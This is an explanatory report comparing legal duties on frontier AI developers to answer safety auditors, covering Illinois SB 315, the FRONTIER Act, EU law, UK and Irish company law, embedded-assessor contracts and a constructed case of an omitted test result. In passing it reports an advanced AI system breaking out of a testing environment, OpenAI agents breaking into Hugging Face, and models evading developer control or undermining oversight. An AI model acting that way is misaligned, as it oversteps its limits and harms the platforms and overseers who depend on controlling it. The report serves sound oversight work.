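# Legal duties on AI developers to answer safety auditors, and the sharing of information between auditors and regulators

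## Safety disclosures and the new audit laws

In an AI safety audit, a body independent of an AI developer examines what the developer claims about the dangers of its models and about its measures against them. The developers concerned are frontier developers, which train the largest general-purpose models; American statutes and bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations for a model. These companies have for some years published documents on how dangerous their models are and how they manage the danger, at first voluntarily. California and New York now require part of this disclosure by law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to make large developers hire an outside auditor every year. A bill in Congress would create a similar duty nationwide.

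### What developers disclose

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, fully lists its compulsory disclosures. Nearly all of them concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as theft or murder; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes faulty medical advice and buggy code, which harm people one at a time.

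A safety framework (in the statute, a "frontier AI framework") is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting these risks. From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer, one whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year, to publish a framework and comply with it. The company chooses its own capability thresholds, but the framework must describe how it sets them, which safeguards follow from its assessments, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how it manages the risks of models used inside the company. The company must review the framework once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

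Frontier developers must publish a model report, usually as a "system card" or "model card", with each new or substantially modified model. Every developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model's success rate on a test, for example, would appear in these summaries. The summaries must be machine-readable to help outsiders verify claims, but the company keeps the test records.

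Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The public does not see these summaries, because the Illinois General Assembly exempted them from the state's freedom of information law. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

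Illinois law and the proposed federal law define an incident differently. Illinois counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, counts any loss of control. When its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, Rep. Erin Houchin said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If a developer lost control of a model in this way and nobody was hurt, it would have to report the incident under the federal bill. In Illinois, it would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

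### What the public record leaves out

The same Illinois statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and explain the redactions. Both rules are sensible, but readers have to trust that a statement is true because much of what would prove it is legitimately secret.

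*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by a large group of researchers from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, points out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions under which a developer ran a test. They also rarely show whether the conclusion holds beyond those conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Even a complete record would need an expert to interpret it. Outside researchers can test a released model themselves, but they learn little from this about earlier versions, models that the company keeps for internal use, or the tests that informed the decision to release.

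Some developers give outsiders access, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Such organisations may gain if the law requires audits, so the researchers' proposed remedy should be treated with some care. Their diagnosis is harder to dispute, because the redaction rules in the statutes support its main point.

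### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

An evaluator tests what a model can do. For example, it might give the model access to a simulated computer network and count how often the model breaks in. An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. This may involve reading test logs, interviewing staff and asking why the company discarded a result. One organisation can do both jobs, and an auditor often needs an evaluator's skills, but a good test result is not an audit opinion. A regulator is a public authority with powers under a statute. In Illinois, the emergency management agency receives most of the filings, and only the Attorney General can sue.

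The word "audit" can refer to two different kinds of review. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the applicable rules, including those it wrote for itself, so a company with a lax framework can pass every year. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the rules and safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Under the Illinois system, a developer tests its model and publishes a summary of the results in a model report on or before release. Once a year it hires an auditor, which must have no financial interest in the developer and whose fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and other materials reasonably necessary for its work, though the developer may impose security rules on this access. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how sound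 its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

At every stage of that route, the claim passes through the developer, which picks the auditor, supplies the records and makes the redactions before the state or the public reads anything. The Illinois General Assembly's audit procedure includes no step at which the auditor writes to the state directly. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full, unredacted reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

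### Which instruments require what

Illinois based much of its law on California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act. Both use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client memorandum for the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires an independent audit. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

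Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that day, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a registration that covers its ownership, offices and contacts. The framework duties begin on January 1, 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, advises companies to start from the documents they have prepared for California and New York and to look for an auditor before 2028. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, so no developer has yet gone through one under a state mandate, and evidence on how one would go has to come from elsewhere.

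The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set up both kinds of review at the federal level. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill sorts companies into tiers by their finances over the preceding 36 months. All frontier developers would have to publish model reports and report incidents. A large frontier developer, with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, would also need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit. A very large one, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the IVO would continually assess whether the company's framework,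 governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws includes an adequacy assessment like this. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill contains no technical test for any of this. An applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a supporter of the bill, sees this as a strength because detailed standards in a statute would not keep up with the models. Congress would also be leaving the hardest question, how much safety is enough and how to tell, to bodies that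 do not yet exist.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. As of September, it had seen no action since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported on December 1 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its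 sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Rep. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee in the next Congress, according to Keith (2026) in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

The rewrite matters to Illinois in particular. The July text would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting), and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Her November 19 outline would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported; she had not released the full text. It is unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Illinois already lets a developer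 satisfy its act by complying with a federal law that the agency has designated as equivalent, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

Unlike the audit laws, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. The National Law Review describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports of both. The accord contains no penalties, names no supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish an audit report. By signing it, the companies accepted outside review in principle, and Congress could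 later write the steps into law.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main disclosures or controls | Outside review | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | No audit duty | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, same revenue line | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | No audit duty | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
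| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; extra duties above $500 million revenue | As in New York, plus regular summaries of internal-use risk | Yearly compliance audit from January 2028 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and AI spending | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; IVO assessment as well for very large ones | Bill, under revision |
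| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, internal checks, board oversight | External auditor or evaluator, on terms the company sets | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 |

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer's safety framework requires it to add safeguards before releasing any model that succeeds in 10% or more of its runs on a certain cyber test. Its staff run the test 200 times, and the model succeeds in 6 runs, or 3%. The model report gives this figure and concludes that the model is below the framework's threshold for cyberattacks.

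The staff also ran the test in a second set-up. A set-up is everything around the model during a test, such as its instructions, software tools and time limit for each attempt. In the second set-up, the model succeeded in 28 of 200 runs, or 14%. The model report does not mention this set-up.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) are about 1.4% to 6.4% for the first result and 9.9% to 19.5% for the second, so they do not overlap. The second interval starts just below 10%, so even the worse result leaves a little doubt about whether the model's true success rate is above that threshold. The developer might have a decent reason for leaving out the second result, such as a fault in the set-up that let the model cheat. Or the second set-up might imitate a determined attacker better than the first. Readers of the model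 report cannot weigh these possibilities because they don't know there was a second result.

Under the Illinois text, the developer must summarise the results of assessments that it conducted "pursuant to" its framework. It could argue that the framework required only the first set-up and that the second was research. But the act also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban is in the same section as the rules on the framework and the model report, and the yearly audit covers compliance with that whole section, so an Illinois auditor would have grounds to ask whether the 3% figure was misleading. The compliance audit in the July text of the FRONTIER Act covers only the developer's compliance with its own framework, so an auditor might stop after finding that the company had run the test it promised.

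All this assumes that the auditor learns of the 14% result. Must the developer reveal it if the auditor asks for all cyber tests, or if the auditor does not know to ask? If the developer refuses, what consequences does it face? If the auditor does see the result, may it tell the regulator, and will the public ever hear of it? What standard should any of them use to decide whether 3% or 14% is the right description of the model?

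## The duty to answer an auditor

Outsiders who read an AI developer's unpublished records today nearly always do so by agreement with the company, which can refuse or set conditions. A legal duty to answer removes some of that choice, and how much depends on each statute's wording on who must answer, who decides which questions are relevant, what counts as an answer and how long it may take.

### Access by contract

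OpenAI described its terms for outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), which collects developers' answers to a questionnaire. Anyone may publish their own tests of a released model. Results from pre-release testing fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI has the final say on the content of its system cards. Under such terms, an evaluator that found the constructed example's 14% result before release would need the company's consent to publish it.

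METR, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, negotiated wider access for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also let it review unpublished evidence about the control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its unpublished evidence METR could make public.

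In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked a redaction. CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment for the work.

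OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing this investigation, but it also controlled how much time the investigators had. OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'.

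### The embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on September 12 that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and critics have since cited that phrase against him, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

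The first partner Anthropic announced was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic would pay for Faculty's staff to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC quotes Anthropic as admitting that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The company was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money. In November METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, and the findings prompted calls for new regulation.

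OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), and may talk with the responsible staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the full list.

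Each assessor gets only partial access to OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

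Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control. Their access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR.

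Another term bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. The Illinois act does not expressly give auditors either right.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees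 outside the approved list. OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols for the programme, but it selects which employees Apollo may interview.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, while it was still negotiating those contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

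Balesni wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not describe her own case in these terms, but warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their open letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier company statement making a similar charge, along with a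 Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that it generally keeps employment matters private. An outsider cannot tell from this evidence which account is right.

The dispute matters for audits even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. When a contract governs an audit, the company's policies determine what an employee may tell an assessor, and the company interprets those policies afterwards. An employee who is unsure what is allowed will probably say less. Balesni said that some former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. A statute that required employees to answer an auditor would at least give them a lawful reason to speak.

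The Illinois act is narrower. It bars retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's (2026) summary of the signed act. It may not protect an engineer who answers an auditor's question about a discarded test, because the answer may not count as a report of either.

### Who must answer, and who decides what is relevant

Company law offers a tested alternative, because financial auditors also depend on the records and staff of the business that pays them. Under section 499 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor may see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at all times. The auditor may also require information and explanations from any officer or employee, anyone who holds the books, and any British subsidiary and its staff and auditors. Section 500 lets the auditor require a parent company to obtain this information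 from its foreign subsidiaries.

The British duty also covers anyone who held one of these positions at the time in question but has since left, so a company cannot end a witness's duty to answer by dismissing him. To encourage people to answer candidly, the act prevents prosecutors from using their answers against them, except in a case about misleading the auditor or failing to answer.

Section 387 of Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* (Irish Statute Book, 2014) places the duty on a company's officers and defines "officer" to include every employee. Employees must therefore supply both what they know and what they can obtain.

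The American texts put the duty only on the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have to give its auditor access to personnel, but the employees would have no duty to the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly did not mention staff in its access clause.

The texts also differ on who decides what the audit needs. A British auditor may require whatever he or she "thinks necessary", and the Irish wording is almost the same. An Illinois auditor gets what is "reasonably necessary" to meet its obligations, and the federal bill uses the same phrase. A British company has little room to object once its auditor honestly thinks something is necessary. An American developer can reply that no reasonable auditor would need a document, and the auditor must then argue that something it has not seen is relevant. Neither the Illinois audit clause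 nor the federal one names anyone who could settle the argument quickly.

The American wording responds to reasonable concerns, but a legislature can deal with most of them by controlling how the auditor reads sensitive material, while leaving the auditor to decide what it needs to read. An AI developer's model weights and training methods would be valuable to a rival or a hostile government, and every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. AI auditing also lacks a long professional practice that would help distinguish a normal request from a broad search with no specific purpose.

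### What the auditor gets, and how soon

An auditor of AI tests needs several kinds of evidence. Test logs, if kept, show what happened in a run. Staff can explain why the company chose one set-up over another, which the logs may not record. With access to the model and the test software, the auditor can repeat a run to check the reported result.

The Illinois clause covers "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Wilson Sonsini describes the same rule in the signed version. In ordinary usage "materials" means documents and data. An auditor could argue that the clause also covers interviews, because the audit report must explain any deviation from the rules and assess whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Either would be hard to do from documents alone. Still, a developer could resist,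 so the auditor would be wise to write interviews into its contract before starting, which would leave the most useful part of a compulsory audit to negotiation.

The federal bill is clearer. Section 4(c)(1) lists materials, records, personnel, systems and all other information reasonably necessary for the compliance audit. Section 5(e) gives an IVO, the licensed body that would assess the largest developers, unredacted access to the same things on request.

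The EU's Digital Services Act has a comparable clause for the largest online platforms and search engines, which must undergo an independent audit every year. Under Article 37(2), they must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer oral or written questions, and refrain from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. The right to ask questions orally matters when the auditor suspects that something is missing but cannot say which file to request.

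Among these texts, only the Irish law sets a fixed deadline. An officer must comply within two days, but has a defence if that was not reasonably possible and the officer complied as soon as it was possible. British law requires an answer without delay. The federal bill requires "timely" access, and the Illinois clause contains no deadline. Two days would be too short to assemble the full records of a large test programme, but it is enough to answer a question such as "Did you test the model in any other way?" A developer that took two months to answer that question could release another model before then.

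| Text | Who must answer | Test of relevance | What they must give | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Companies Act 2006, ss. 499–501 | Officers, employees, holders of the books, British subsidiaries and their people, former holders of these roles | What the auditor thinks necessary | Books, accounts, vouchers, information, explanations | Without delay |
| Irish Companies Act 2014, s. 387 | Officers, including every employee | What the auditor thinks necessary | Information and explanations they have or can procure | Two days |
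| EU Digital Services Act, Art. 37(2) | The platform company | "Relevant" data | Data, premises, oral or written answers | Fast enough for a timely audit |
| Illinois SB 315, s. 10(d)(1) | The developer | "Reasonably necessary" | Materials | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, s. 4(c)(1) | The developer | "Reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, personnel, systems, other information | "Timely" |
| FRONTIER Act, s. 5(e) | The very large developer | "Reasonably necessary" | The same, unredacted, on request | "Timely" |
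| EU AI Act, Arts. 91–92 | The model's provider | What the Commission needs to assess compliance or investigate systemic risk | Documents, information, access to the model | By the date in the request |

### When the regulator asks the questions itself

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. If the information it receives is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. It gained the power to enforce these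 rules in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month.

This arrangement removes one weakness of the Illinois audit, since the developer does not choose who questions it. But it relies on one public authority to ask all the questions. The Commission has to suspect a problem, or at least decide to look, whereas an auditor comes every year regardless.

In Europe, private evaluators get their access from a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign it commit to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators cannot demand anything under Articles 91 and 92 unless the Commission appoints them.

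### Reading rooms, secrets and privilege

A developer can comply with the Illinois access clause and still make the auditor's work very difficult. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, it may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Illinois does not require these restrictions to be reasonable, nor does the federal bill for its compliance audit. For IVOs, however, the bill requires a developer's security rules to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access.

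Suppose the auditor in the constructed example wants to read the transcripts of all 400 runs, at ten minutes each. That would take one person about 67 hours, or more than eight working days. Without notes, the auditor could remember the totals of 6 and 28 successes, but could not compare hundreds of transcripts to find out whether the model had cheated in the second set-up. Nor could the auditor later show another expert how it reached its view. If the company also banned outside software from the room, the auditor could not use AI tools to shorten the work, which METR's team was able to do at OpenAI.

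A reasonable compromise would let the auditor see secret information, take notes and run its own analysis, but only on a secure computer that never leaves the building. According to MINT Research, the auditing institute AVERI has piloted a way to give auditors secure access to unpublished information.

Under the American texts, a developer should not be able to refuse an auditor outright by citing trade secrets, because both texts explicitly entitle the auditor to unredacted versions of published documents. This improves on Apollo's contract, which lets OpenAI withhold information to protect intellectual property. The Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential, provided this does not impair the audit.

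Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, is a stronger ground for refusal. British law expressly exempts privileged information from the auditor's questions. The American audit clauses do not mention privilege, but a developer would surely claim it, partly because American courts usually hold that a company gives up the privilege if it shows its lawyers' advice to an outside auditor. A company might route every awkward test through its legal department to avoid disclosing it, but privilege should not cover the test itself. The fact that the model succeeded in 28 of 200 runs is not privileged, even if a lawyer's memo about the 14% result is.

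Some of the evidence may belong to other people. Logs of how a model behaves in use can contain customers' conversations. A contractor may have run a test on its own computers under a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The British act covers anyone who holds the company's books, but the Illinois act imposes no duty on contractors. The developer must hand over its own copy, if it has one. Developers could avoid the problem by writing the auditor's right of access into every testing contract and removing customers' names from the logs beforehand.

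### Records that nobody kept

A duty to answer is of little use if the company kept no records. British company law separately requires every company to keep accounting records that show and explain its transactions, for three years if it is private and six if it is public. This requirement applies even to companies that need no audit. Under section 475 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a small company that claims the audit exemption must state on its balance sheet that its directors acknowledge their responsibilities for accounting records.

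The Illinois act requires much less. A large developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, and any developer must keep whatever it redacts from a published document for five years. The July text of the federal bill has similar rules. Neither requires a developer to keep its test logs. A company could publish the 3% figure and delete the transcripts of all 400 runs a month later, before its first audit, without breaking these retention rules.

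A useful record of an AI test has to identify the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the time allowed, the scoring method and what the model did in each run. If any of these is missing, the auditor may be unable to repeat the test. If the developer says a fault in the second set-up let the model cheat, the transcripts could prove it. But if the developer kept only the 14% figure, the auditor has no good basis for accepting or rejecting that explanation. Access to "systems" may not help, because a developer can delete old checkpoints as well as logs.

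New York's legislature included a duty of this kind in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before later amendments. That version required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for the life of the model plus five years. A similar clause in the Illinois act would require some storage and staff time from developers. It would also have to cover tests that the company calls research; otherwise it would not apply to the second set-up.

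The U.S. House of Representatives bill and the Illinois act indirectly push developers to keep some records, because a developer must show that it followed its framework and an auditor will not accept assurances alone. But this gives developers more reason to keep records of tests that went well than of tests that went badly.

### The request for all test runs

In the constructed example, the auditor does not know that the second set-up exists. It could write to the developer as follows:

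> Please provide the records of every pre-release test of this model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, in every set-up, whether or not your safety framework required the test. Include runs that you stopped, discarded or classed as research, and any by contractors or affiliates. For each set-up, state the instructions, tools, time limit, number of runs and number of successes, and attach the transcripts. List any runs whose records no longer exist. Please also name the people who decided which results to put in the model report, so that we can interview them.

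The second sentence stops the developer from omitting a result by calling it something else. Because the request also covers lost records, the developer has to admit any gap in its files.

Under the Illinois act, the developer should hand over the 14% result. The auditor has to check for misleading statements, and it cannot judge whether the 3% figure was misleading if it sees only the runs that produced it. The developer might argue that research runs are not "reasonably necessary", but that would be weak. The developer would have better grounds to refuse the interviews.

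The outcome is less certain under the federal compliance audit, because a developer whose framework required only the first set-up could call the second irrelevant. The auditor would have to rely on its duty to assess the company's internal controls, which surely include how staff decide which results count. An IVO would have a much easier case, because it would be judging whether the company's risk monitoring is adequate, and a test in which the model crossed the company's own danger threshold is plainly relevant to that. It could also question the staff.

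The British and Irish provisions concern financial accounts and would not apply to this test. If a legislature borrowed their wording for AI audits, an auditor who thought the second result necessary could ask about it, and any employee who knew about it would have to answer. The Digital Services Act wording would also cover the result as relevant data and let the auditor ask about it in person. In the EU, the Commission could demand it under Article 91. An assessor under a contract like Apollo's would get it only if the agreed scope included cyber tests, and OpenAI's four pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards.

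The Illinois clause gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, whether or not the auditor asks for it, whereas an IVO has access "upon request". Even under the Illinois clause, a developer could give its auditor the password to a folder of 10,000 test runs without mentioning the 200 that matter. British law addresses this problem in section 418 of the Companies Act, which requires the directors' report to state that, as far as each director is aware, the auditor knows of all the information relevant to the audit, and that the director has taken the proper steps to make sure. Neither American audit clause requires anyone at the developer to sign such a statement.

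## Penalties for refusing or misleading an auditor

A developer that wants to keep a test result from its auditor can ignore the question, answer it months late, lie, or give a true answer that creates a false impression. In the constructed example, the auditor asks for the records of every cyber test in every set-up. If the developer replies that the model succeeded in 6 of 200 runs and attaches those 200 transcripts, the reply is true, but the auditor still does not know about the 14% result.

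Penalties for refusing or misleading an auditor vary widely between jurisdictions. Britain punishes lying to an auditor far more heavily than silence. Illinois has a fine for lying but none that clearly covers silence. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would impose a heavy fine for refusing access but does not expressly forbid lying to the auditor.

### Britain and Ireland

Section 501 of Britain's Companies Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor information that is "misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular". It covers spoken and written answers to any question the auditor is entitled to ask. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. If the section applied to AI tests, the reply about 6 of 200 runs would probably count as misleading, as long as the person who gave it knew about the other 200.

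Failing to answer an auditor promptly is a lesser offence, unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable. The maximum penalty for answering late or not at all is a level 3 fine, which is £1,000 in England and Wales. The person the auditor asked is liable. If a parent company fails to obtain information from a foreign subsidiary, the parent and any officer at fault are liable.

These offences apply only when somebody asks a question. The directors' statement that the auditor knows of all the relevant information also covers some information that nobody asked for. A director who knows this statement is false and takes no reasonable steps to stop the board approving it can also go to prison for up to two years. Under a similar rule for AI audits, a director who knew of the 14% result would have to make sure the auditor heard about it.

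In Ireland, an officer or employee who misses the two-day deadline in section 387 commits a "category 2 offence", according to the Irish Statute Book. The penalty could in theory reach five years in prison and a €50,000 fine, compared with a £1,000 fine for a British employee who ignores an auditor. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer is an offence in the same category.

### American securities law

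Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 303 forbids the officers and directors of a listed company, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the company's auditor in order to make its financial statements materially misleading.

Rule 13b2-2, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, is more specific about half-truths. A director or officer may not make a materially false statement to an auditor, or leave out a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. If the rule covered AI tests, an officer who told an auditor about 6 successes but not about 28 others would fit this description well.

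Neither provision requires anyone to answer. Leaving out a fact is a breach only if the fact was needed to correct something the officer said, so an officer who says nothing breaches neither provision. But both provisions penalise individuals, so a director who lies cannot leave the company's shareholders to pay the penalty. A wilful breach is also a crime.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to pay a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to have an audit performed, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the company pays, and only the state Attorney General can sue.

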